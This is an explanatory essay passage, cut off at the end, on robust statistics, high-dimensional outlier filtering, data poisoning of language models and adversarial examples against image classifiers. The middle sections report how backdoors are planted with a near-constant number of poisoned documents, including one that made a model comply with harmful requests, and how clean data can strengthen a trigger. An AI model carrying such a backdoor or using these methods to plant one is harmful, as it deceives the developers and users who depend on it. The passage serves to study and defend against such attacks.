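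Hampel shows the effect on famous real data. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published measurements of how much two drugs prolonged sleep. The statistician known as Student used them in 1908 to illustrate a new test, and textbooks kept reprinting them as an example of normally distributed data. Of the ten differences between the drugs, nine lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6 hours. The mean of all ten is 1.58, while nine robust estimators of very different types and the plain mean of the nine smaller values all fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range meant to contain the true difference, runs from 0.70 to 2.46. An interval based on the 20% trimmed mean runs from 0.87 to 1.79, about half the length. Nobody knows whether the 4.6 was an error or an unusual patient, but it has a large effect on the mean and the interval around it.

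### The Princeton study

By 1970 statisticians had proposed many robust estimators, but the theory covered mainly very large samples. Tukey, Huber, Hampel and Peter Bickel were all at Princeton that academic year. Huber recalls that David Andrews suggested a joint project just before Christmas, to be finished by early June. Most of the group would rather have worked on harder problems, such as fitting lines to data, but only a narrow study had a chance of being finished in time. *Robust Estimates of Location* (Andrews, Hampel and four others, 1972) reported the results. It started from the premise that nobody knows exactly the conditions behind a set of data, so an estimator has to perform well under a range of them.

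The group tested the estimators by simulation. A computer drew samples from distributions with known centres, applied every estimator to each sample and recorded how widely the estimates scattered. Hampel counts about 70 estimators and about 20 distributions, while Huber remembers 68 estimators and Kafadar gives 64. Most samples had 20 measurements, and some had 5, 10 or 40.

The distributions ranged from the normal, or Gaussian, to some with very frequent extreme values. In each "one-wild" sample, exactly one measurement came from a normal distribution ten times as wide as the one that produced the others. The computer generated "slash" values by dividing a normal value by a random number between 0 and 1, which often produces huge results. Tukey called the slash "as unrealistic as the Gaussian but in the opposite direction".

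Box's phrase "of a kind which occur in practice" evidently left room for even experts to disagree about which distributions to include. Huber wanted to include the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails. Tukey resisted because he thought it was too close to the normal to be worth including. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that its tails were too heavy to be of practical interest.

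Huber writes that the simulation's own random error could easily exceed the differences between estimators. The group reduced this error with what Tukey called a "Monte Carlo swindle". For most of the test distributions, they generated each value by dividing a normal value by an independent positive one. The estimators were applied only to the results, but the group knew both parts and could use them to calculate the estimators' variances more precisely.

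The mean did so badly that, in Hampel's words, the book includes it "only marginally", for reference. Trimmed means and Huber's estimator did quite well, but where very distant outliers were possible, they were less efficient than a type of estimator that Hampel had designed. Huber's estimator gives a value at 102 the same pull as one just past the cutoff, whereas Hampel's gradually reduces the pull as the distance grows and ignores values beyond a certain point. On the sleep data, one estimator of Hampel's type gave 1.29.

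The original study left out the method that most working scientists used, which was to reject outliers by some rule and average the rest. Bickel, Hampel and Huber tested several such rules in a follow-up in 1972. When the bad values were far away and clearly separate from the good ones, the rules did about as well as the best robust estimators. They did considerably worse when the distribution just had somewhat more data than the normal at moderate distances from the centre. Such a rule gives a value full weight up to a limit and none beyond it, and many values in those samples lay near the limit. The rules also differed greatly from one another, and some did badly.

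Kafadar credits the study with making simulation acceptable as evidence in statistics, at a time when many statisticians trusted only mathematical proof. According to Huber, Tukey concluded from this line of work that it matters little which robust method people use, as long as they use one. They can also calculate the classical answer, and need to think hard only when the two answers differ enough to matter, as they do for the sleep data.

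### Removing the bad points or modelling them

Many people's first reaction to the parcel example is that somebody should notice the 102 and correct it, and Hampel largely agrees. He says that good practical statisticians had always set strange values aside, and that even a crude rule for doing so "will at least prevent the worst". In his view, the theory of robust estimation partly gives this habit a sound basis. But in 1973 he already saw a growing danger in computers processing data that nobody had looked at.

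A computer needs an explicit rule for rejecting readings, and the obvious one, which rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, fails on the parcel. With the 102 included, the mean is 28.36 and the standard deviation is 41.17, so the 102 is 1.79 standard deviations from the mean and stays in. Even a reading of a million would stay in, because no value in a sample of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. An extreme value increases the standard deviation along with its own distance from the mean, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Rejection rules may also discard good values.

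A rule that starts from robust estimates works much better. The median of the five readings is 10.0, and the median distance from it is 0.1, so the 102 lies 920 such distances away. But someone who detects outliers this way has already used a robust estimator. The two approaches are best treated as complementary. The robust estimate limits the damage and exposes the odd values, and a person then finds out what happened. Hampel wanted programs to report outliers separately so that someone could investigate them, because whether 4.6 extra hours of sleep was a copying error or a discovery cannot be determined from a statistic.

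Box objected more fundamentally, arguing that if the data do not follow the normal distribution, the statistician should write down a better model and apply classical methods to it. A model with heavier tails would automatically give extreme values less weight. Those who capped or trimmed the data were expressing a belief about the tails anyway, and Box thought it healthier to state such beliefs openly, where others could examine and change them.

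The disagreement became personal at a meeting of the US Army Research Office in 1978. As Huber tells it, Box reminded Tukey that he, Box, had invented the term and could define robustness however he liked. Tukey thought robustness belonged to the procedure, while Box wanted a robust model and untouched data. Huber compares the question to the chicken and the egg, and his theorem supports the comparison. Classical methods applied to the least favourable distribution, which has a normal middle and exponential tails, produce exactly the estimator with the cutoff, so adopting that model gives the same estimate as capping the deviations at the matching k.

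The two approaches differ more when nobody knows what the errors look like. Box's approach requires a family of possible distributions, and Box admitted that the list of possible complications, such as heavy tails, skewness and dependence between successive errors, is endless. Hampel complained that some statisticians replaced a simple strict model with a complicated one that was just as strict. Small samples contain little information about the tails, so the choice of model rests mostly on judgment, as Box accepted. The contamination model is better suited to a few unexplained bad values because it gives a guarantee without requiring a guess at the contaminating distribution H.

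Box was right that statisticians had concentrated on outliers at the expense of other departures from their assumptions. One of his examples was a study by Coen, Gomme and Kendall, who found highly significant relationships between British share prices and both car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier. Their analysis assumed that successive errors were unconnected, although share prices in one quarter are closely related to those in the quarter before. When Box and Newbold allowed for this connection, the apparent effects vanished, and the current share price forecast future prices much better. Capping extreme values would not have revealed the mistake, because the individual values were fine. Even an estimator with a 50% breakdown point, which is robust to bad values, may have no protection against dependence between observations.

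Sometimes the extreme values are correct and essential. Hampel's example is income, where the average depends heavily on a few very rich people. If nine people earn £30,000 and one earns £2 million, the median is £30,000. A tax office that multiplied the median by ten would expect a total income of £300,000, when the true total is £2.27 million. For a quantity like this, Hampel saw little remedy except to study the largest values with great care and "otherwise hope and pray".

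## Training data that someone has altered

Training data for learned systems can be harder to handle than the data in the parcel example, where each observation was a single number and the bad reading was an accident. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a record of 10,000 numbers, and some of the records may come from a person who wants the finished model to misbehave. Researchers call this tampering *data poisoning*. Since 2016, computer scientists have had fast methods that estimate the centre of such data almost as well as theory allows. The guarantees for these methods depend on the fraction of bad data, but recent experiments on language models suggest that the fraction is the wrong measure for some attacks.

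### Why the median fails coordinate by coordinate

Huber's opponent adds bad values without seeing the good ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) assumes a stronger opponent, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction e of it with arbitrary points. The task is still to estimate the centre, which is a list of d numbers when each record has d numbers. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated centre and the true one.

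The obvious approach is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose that the good values of every coordinate are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the records are bad. In an example from Vepakomma, the attacker makes the bad records far too high in every coordinate at once. This pushes each median up, as it did with single numbers, but only by 0.0127. Nobody looking at one coordinate would worry about that. But by Pythagoras's theorem, the total error is

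√(d × 0.0127²) = 0.0127 × √d

For d = 10,000 this is 1.27, a hundred times the error in a single coordinate. In general, the error grows like e√d.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can be just as far off if the bad points all lie in the same direction. Tukey had proposed a median that avoids this problem. It is a point with about half of the data on each side, whichever direction you look in, and its error stays on the order of e however many dimensions there are. But finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and the best known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a "striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency".

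An error on the order of e is unavoidable, as it is in one dimension. Two normal distributions whose centres are about e apart overlap almost entirely. By adding the right bad points to each, an opponent can make the two mixtures identical, and then nobody can tell which centre is the true one, however much data they have.

Deleting outliers first doesn't help much either, because in many dimensions a bad point need not look unusual. With 10,000 coordinates, nearly all good points lie between 97 and 103 from the true centre, because the small deviations in each coordinate combine to a distance of about √10,000 = 100. An attacker can place the bad points 100 from the centre as well, all in the same direction. Filtering by distance then can't separate them from the good points, and if they make up 1% of the data, they shift the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

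### Filtering by variance

The attacker's points do leave a trace when considered together. To shift the mean by s, a fraction e of the points must lie s/e away on average in the direction of the shift. Variance depends on squared distance, so these points add roughly

e × (s/e)² = s²/e

to the variance in that direction. In the example s is 1 and e is 0.01, so the variance is about 100 where it should be 1.

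The filtering algorithm of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, uses this trace. In its simplest version, it assumes that the good data are normal with a variance of 1 in every direction. It then works as follows:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points, and find the direction in which their variance differs most from 1. A direction is a weighted combination of the coordinates, and standard matrix calculations find the extreme one without trying them all.
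3. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1, within a multiple of e × log(1/e), return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times more points than the good data could account for, and delete every point beyond it.
5. Go back to step 2 with the points that are left.

In the example, the bad points lie about 99 from the mean along the suspicious direction and the good points lie within about 7, so one pass removes all the bad points and practically no good ones. If an attacker spreads the bad points over several directions, the algorithm has to repeat the steps. It may remove some good points too, but the threshold in step 4 ensures that roughly three-quarters or more of the removed points are bad, so the data get cleaner with every pass.

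The stopping rule also limits the final error. If the remaining bad points can add no more than about e × log(1/e) to the variance, then s²/e is at most e × log(1/e), so the shift s is at most about e√log(1/e). An attacker can cause a shift of this size by deleting good points. Removing the highest 1% of a normal sample lowers its mean by 0.027 standard deviations and changes the variance too little to trigger the filter.

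The table compares the error rates, leaving out constant multipliers such as the 1.27 above.

| Estimator | Worst-case error | With e = 0.01 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | no limit | no limit |
| Median of each coordinate | e√d | 1 |
| Geometric median | e√d | 1 |
| Filter | e√log(1/e) | 0.02 |
| Tukey's median | e | 0.01, but too slow to compute |

With a million coordinates, the two e√d entries would rise to 10 and the filter's would stay at 0.02.

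These figures assume a very large sample. The filter's guarantee requires on the order of d/e² records, which is 100 million here, and somewhat more with logarithmic factors. With a million records, the mean of clean data would be off by about 0.1 from chance alone, five times the filter's error in the table.

The filter also depends on knowing the spread of the good data. In the parcel example, the reading of 102 escaped detection because it inflated the standard deviation. Here an inflated variance reveals the bad points, because the variance of the good data is known to be 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues have a more elaborate version for normal data of unknown spread, but it needs roughly d times as many records. If the good data can have any distribution whose variance is below a known limit, the best achievable error is on the order of √e, or 0.1 in the example, according to Diakonikolas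 and Kane.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining data

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get text into the collection. An attacker might do this to implant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, the *trigger*. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the tests do not contain the trigger.

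In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They usually used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount.

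Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. The effect was measured by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

In results published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, the attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smallest model was affected least, the opposite of what would be expected if the percentage decided the outcome. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly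 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

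### A fraction or a number

In robust estimation, adding clean data reduces the harm that a fixed number of bad records can do. If 250 of 100,000 records are bad, the bad fraction e is 0.0025. If the sample grows to 10 million with the same 250 bad records, e falls to 0.000025, and the filter's worst-case error falls almost as steeply. The backdoor experiments show no such benefit from adding clean data.

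Suppose a developer had proved that a training method tolerates 0.1% bad data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. An attacker who needs 250 documents would be more than 600 times below the limit. To exclude the attack, the developer would need a limit under 0.00016%, and would have to halve it every time the training data doubled. A guarantee against this kind of attack is therefore more useful if it specifies a number of documents rather than a percentage.

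The proof could still be correct, because the theorems about filtering limit the error of an estimate that summarises all the data, whereas a backdoor is a narrow behaviour that hardly affects the model's average performance. A likely reason dilution fails is that ordinary text does not contain the trigger. The poisoned documents are a tiny share of the collection, but they make up nearly all of the text from which the model can learn what follows the trigger. Adding clean text without the trigger does not change their share of that text.

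The fraction of corrupted data does matter for average performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining text at random, without any trigger, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew approximately as a power of the corrupted fraction, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. A developer concerned with general quality can therefore sensibly set a limit as a percentage, but that limit gives little information about backdoors.

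### Clean data that strengthen the poison

In Souly's experiments, clean data made little difference to the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it made the attack work. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these examples, and it never answered in German. (Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such seemingly unrelated output if it starts out identical to the model that produced it.)

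Next they added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the question mentioned Michael, and none when it mentioned another name or no name. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect, and even with twenty times as many of them, at most 4% of answers were in German.

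The researchers fixed the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to zero when every example was poisoned. Robust statistics normally treats more contamination as worse, but here a fully poisoned training set was safer than one that was 30% poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the German, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Because they always occur together, the data cannot show which is responsible. Training favours the explanation that requires the smallest change to the model, which here is the task. An ordinary question mentions Michael but involves no list, so the answer stays in English. The clean examples contain the same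 task without any trace of the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name. In the regression model, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.06, so the number of poisoned examples still matters. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72% is not evidence for the model. It also fails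 to explain why a second language model, Gemma, learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions unrelated to numbers. Both results fit the explanation. The effect also occurs outside language models. A small network for recognising handwritten digits learned from 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. When the researchers put the patch on other digits, which they had never mislabelled, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

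A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. Reading the examples one by one would not reveal the German habit either, because each looks normal on its own, like the attacker's points in 10,000 dimensions. The filter could find those points because its designers knew what clean data should look like in every direction, but nobody has a comparable description of clean text.

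Clean data do not always strengthen an attack. In earlier experiments that Clarke and colleagues cite, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased source nearly stopped a trait from passing between models. The effect evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Nearly all of the new language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, on data the researchers constructed for the purpose.

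### Larger models and later training

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic considers it unclear whether a near-constant number of documents would also suffice for larger models, or for more complex behaviours than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, but they tested no number in between, so their results do not establish an exact threshold even for the models they tested.

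The researchers also did not give their pretrained models the further training that a commercial assistant receives. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German. Other studies have found different results on how much later training helps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a poison that made models favour one named entity over another. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, backdoors in models of up to 4 billion parameters survived a full sequence of clean later training.

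Later training can even make a backdoor stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The researchers had implanted a habit that appeared in at most 0.2% of cases after fine-tuning. The habit happened to help the model score well, and after reinforcement learning on unaltered data it appeared in 40% to 98% of cases on inputs like those used in training.

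## Image classifiers under small, chosen changes

An attacker with no access to a model's training data can still alter the inputs the model receives in use. An image classifier may label almost every photograph in a test set correctly, then get most of them wrong after somebody changes each pixel by an amount that people barely notice. Researchers call such an altered input an *adversarial example*, and a classifier that still gives the right answer despite these changes is adversarially robust. This is the narrowest and most mathematically exact meaning of "robust" in machine learning. After more than ten years of research, the best classifier on the main public leaderboard still fails on a quarter of the images in a test with tiny photographs and only ten categories.

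### The discovery

A neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept the parameters fixed and adjusted the pixels instead, looking for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a different label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked unchanged to a person.

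Random noise reduced accuracy far less than chosen changes did. On greyscale images of handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples made for one network also worked to some extent on others. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 and tested the other network on the results. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore make examples using their own network and try them on someone else's.

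### Why tiny changes add up

At first, researchers suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because their outputs vary in such complicated ways. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above zero. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the inputs with positive weights by ε and lower those with negative weights by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

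shift = ε × (mean absolute weight) × (number of inputs)

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255 per input, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the shift is

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The average input contributes only about 0.0003 to this shift. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most contributions would cancel. With equal-sized weights, the typical shift would then be about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. Small errors added up similarly when the median of each coordinate failed on poisoned data.

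For a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the *fast gradient sign method*. It computes whether raising each input would increase or reduce the loss, then moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one calculation per image, while the earlier search took many. With ε set to 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. A network of the same kind, trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, misclassified 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the error stayed at 86% to 90%.

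The success of an attack that takes so little computation supports the linear explanation, but does not prove that networks are linear near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption for a class of networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece, but they did not. The network also switched between pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The way small changes add up still explains why an attacker benefits from having thousands of inputs to change, but it cannot be the whole explanation for deep networks.

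### Measuring robust accuracy

With a limit of ε per input, a classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε

Here f is the classifier and δ is the list of changes to the inputs. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the correctness of the answer on each image, the domain is the set of allowed δ, and the tolerance is zero. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, with ε = 8/255.

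Robust accuracy combines accuracy with stability. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image never changes its answer, so *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, which treats accuracy separately, counts it as maximally robust. But its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, because a tenth of the test images are cats.

The score also measures robustness only near the test images. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that when inputs vary continuously, no classifier with more than one possible answer can be robust around every input, however small ε is. The answer has to change somewhere between an input the classifier labels "cat" and one it labels "dog", and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

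Nobody can try every δ, because even three choices per input value would give about 10^1466 combinations for a single photograph. Testers therefore run an attack, but an image that is still classified correctly may have an adversarial example that the attack did not find. One 2017 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step method, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, all with the same ε, so its true accuracy at that ε is at most 45.8%.

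Weak attacks made many early defences look better than they were. Testers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two increase the model's loss step by step, one looks for the nearest boundary between labels, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries changes using only the model's outputs. According to *Auto-ART*, the developers of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than ten points below the published figure. A fixed set can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommend in their checklist that testers also design attacks for the particular defence and check that each attack has run long enough. Many defences of language models have likewise held up against the attacks their developers tried,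 then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made robustness the explicit goal of training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. They replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

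minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss and S is the set of allowed changes. This is a game against an opponent, like Huber's choice of an estimator. Here, the opponent may alter every image, but only slightly.

The training loop, called *adversarial training*, has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image. Start from a random point within the limit, move every input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any input that has gone past the limit, and repeat. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255.
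3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

The maximum in the formula covers every allowed change, so a very small value would guarantee that no attack works. Step 2 finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked the approximation by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in different places but with very similar losses, which suggests that the approximation is good. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that no attack works.

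The CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. Robustness depended heavily on network size. Very small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed at the robust one and assigned every image to the same category. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. Networks trained with large one-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

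von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, have since proved a related result about size. They measure stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples cannot both fit the examples almost perfectly and be very stable. It needs a number of parameters on the order of the number of examples times the number of inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that would be about 150 million, although the theorem leaves constant factors open and the relevant number of dimensions may be smaller than 3,072. The result also assumes that some error is unavoidable on new data, so "fitting" here includes memorising examples that no rule could predict.

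### Certification by adding noise

A defence that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next one. A *certificate* rules this out for a particular input. It is a proof that no change to the input up to a given size alters the classifier's answer. As of 2019, exact methods of certification worked only on networks of moderate size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this limit by building a new classifier around the existing one.

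To classify an image, their method makes many copies, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every input, and gives the copies to the original classifier. The answer is the label that comes back most often. Let p₁ be the probability of that label on a noisy copy and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than R can then alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

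The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution's values lie. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ −1.28, so the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof does not depend on how the original classifier works. It covers every classifier that returns the top label on 90% of the noisy copies, and identifies the one whose top-label probability would fall most if an attacker moved the image by a distance r. With two labels, this worst-case classifier divides the inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its top-label probability falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given point and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ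 = 0.5, the probability is 0.61 after a move of 0.5, so the label still has a majority, and it falls to one half at a distance of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

In practice, testers estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies return the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5.

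The method works with networks of any size, and Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
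| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps to one pixel value, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixel values. The standard CIFAR-10 attack may change all 3,072 pixel values by 8 steps each, a change of length 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover it. Adding more noise gives larger radii but destroys more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

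Izza and Marques-Silva object that researchers certify only a sample of images, sometimes a few hundred, which proves nothing about inputs outside the sample. This is true of the percentages. However, a user can run Cohen and colleagues' procedure on each new image and reject the image if the radius is too small, although the certificate still does not establish that the label is right.

### Programs whose output changes in proportion

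Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, applied a similar idea to ordinary software. In their definition, a program P is robust if its output changes at most in proportion to its input:

|P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ K × |x − x′|

Under another definition, a program is robust if its output changes by at most K times the change in its input, where K is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity. A program that sorts a list of measurements has it with K = 1, because if no measurement changes by more than 0.1, no entry in the sorted list does either. The definition suits programs that process sensor readings, which are always slightly off. It is quite different from IEEE's definition, since the readings are valid inputs and a crash is not the concern.

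A classifier cannot satisfy this definition directly because its output is a category, which cannot change gradually from "cat" to "dog". Route planners have the same difficulty because a slight slowdown on one road may change the recommended route completely, even though it changes the shortest journey time only slightly.

The definition does apply to the scores a classifier uses to choose its label. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on K for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. These limits are between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. A large K does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out. K also means little without the scores themselves because, as von Berg and colleagues point out, rescaling a network's scores changes K without changing any label.

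The useful quantity is therefore the top score's lead divided by K. Cohen and colleagues, citing later work, note that randomized smoothing works this way. If a label's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability on noisy copies, the score satisfies the proportional rule with K = 1/σ, so K is 2 when σ = 0.5. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a score of 1.28 and keeps its majority until the score reaches zero, so the attacker must move the image by at least 1.28/2 = 0.64, the same radius as before.

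### Progress on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly after 2017, then more slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a record of 73.71%, three points above the 2023 result it used as a benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the RobustBench leaderboard results, which included a slightly higher score by Amini and colleagues.

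| Year | Classifier | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20 steps |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

The classifier in the last row still ranked first on the leaderboard in Bunzel's data of July 2026, when the newest entry dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from a month earlier, lists Bartoldson's classifier first. Work on training methods has continued. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adding information from an image generator's internal representations improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images.

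Much of the improvement came from larger networks and artificial training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect artificial images, it is

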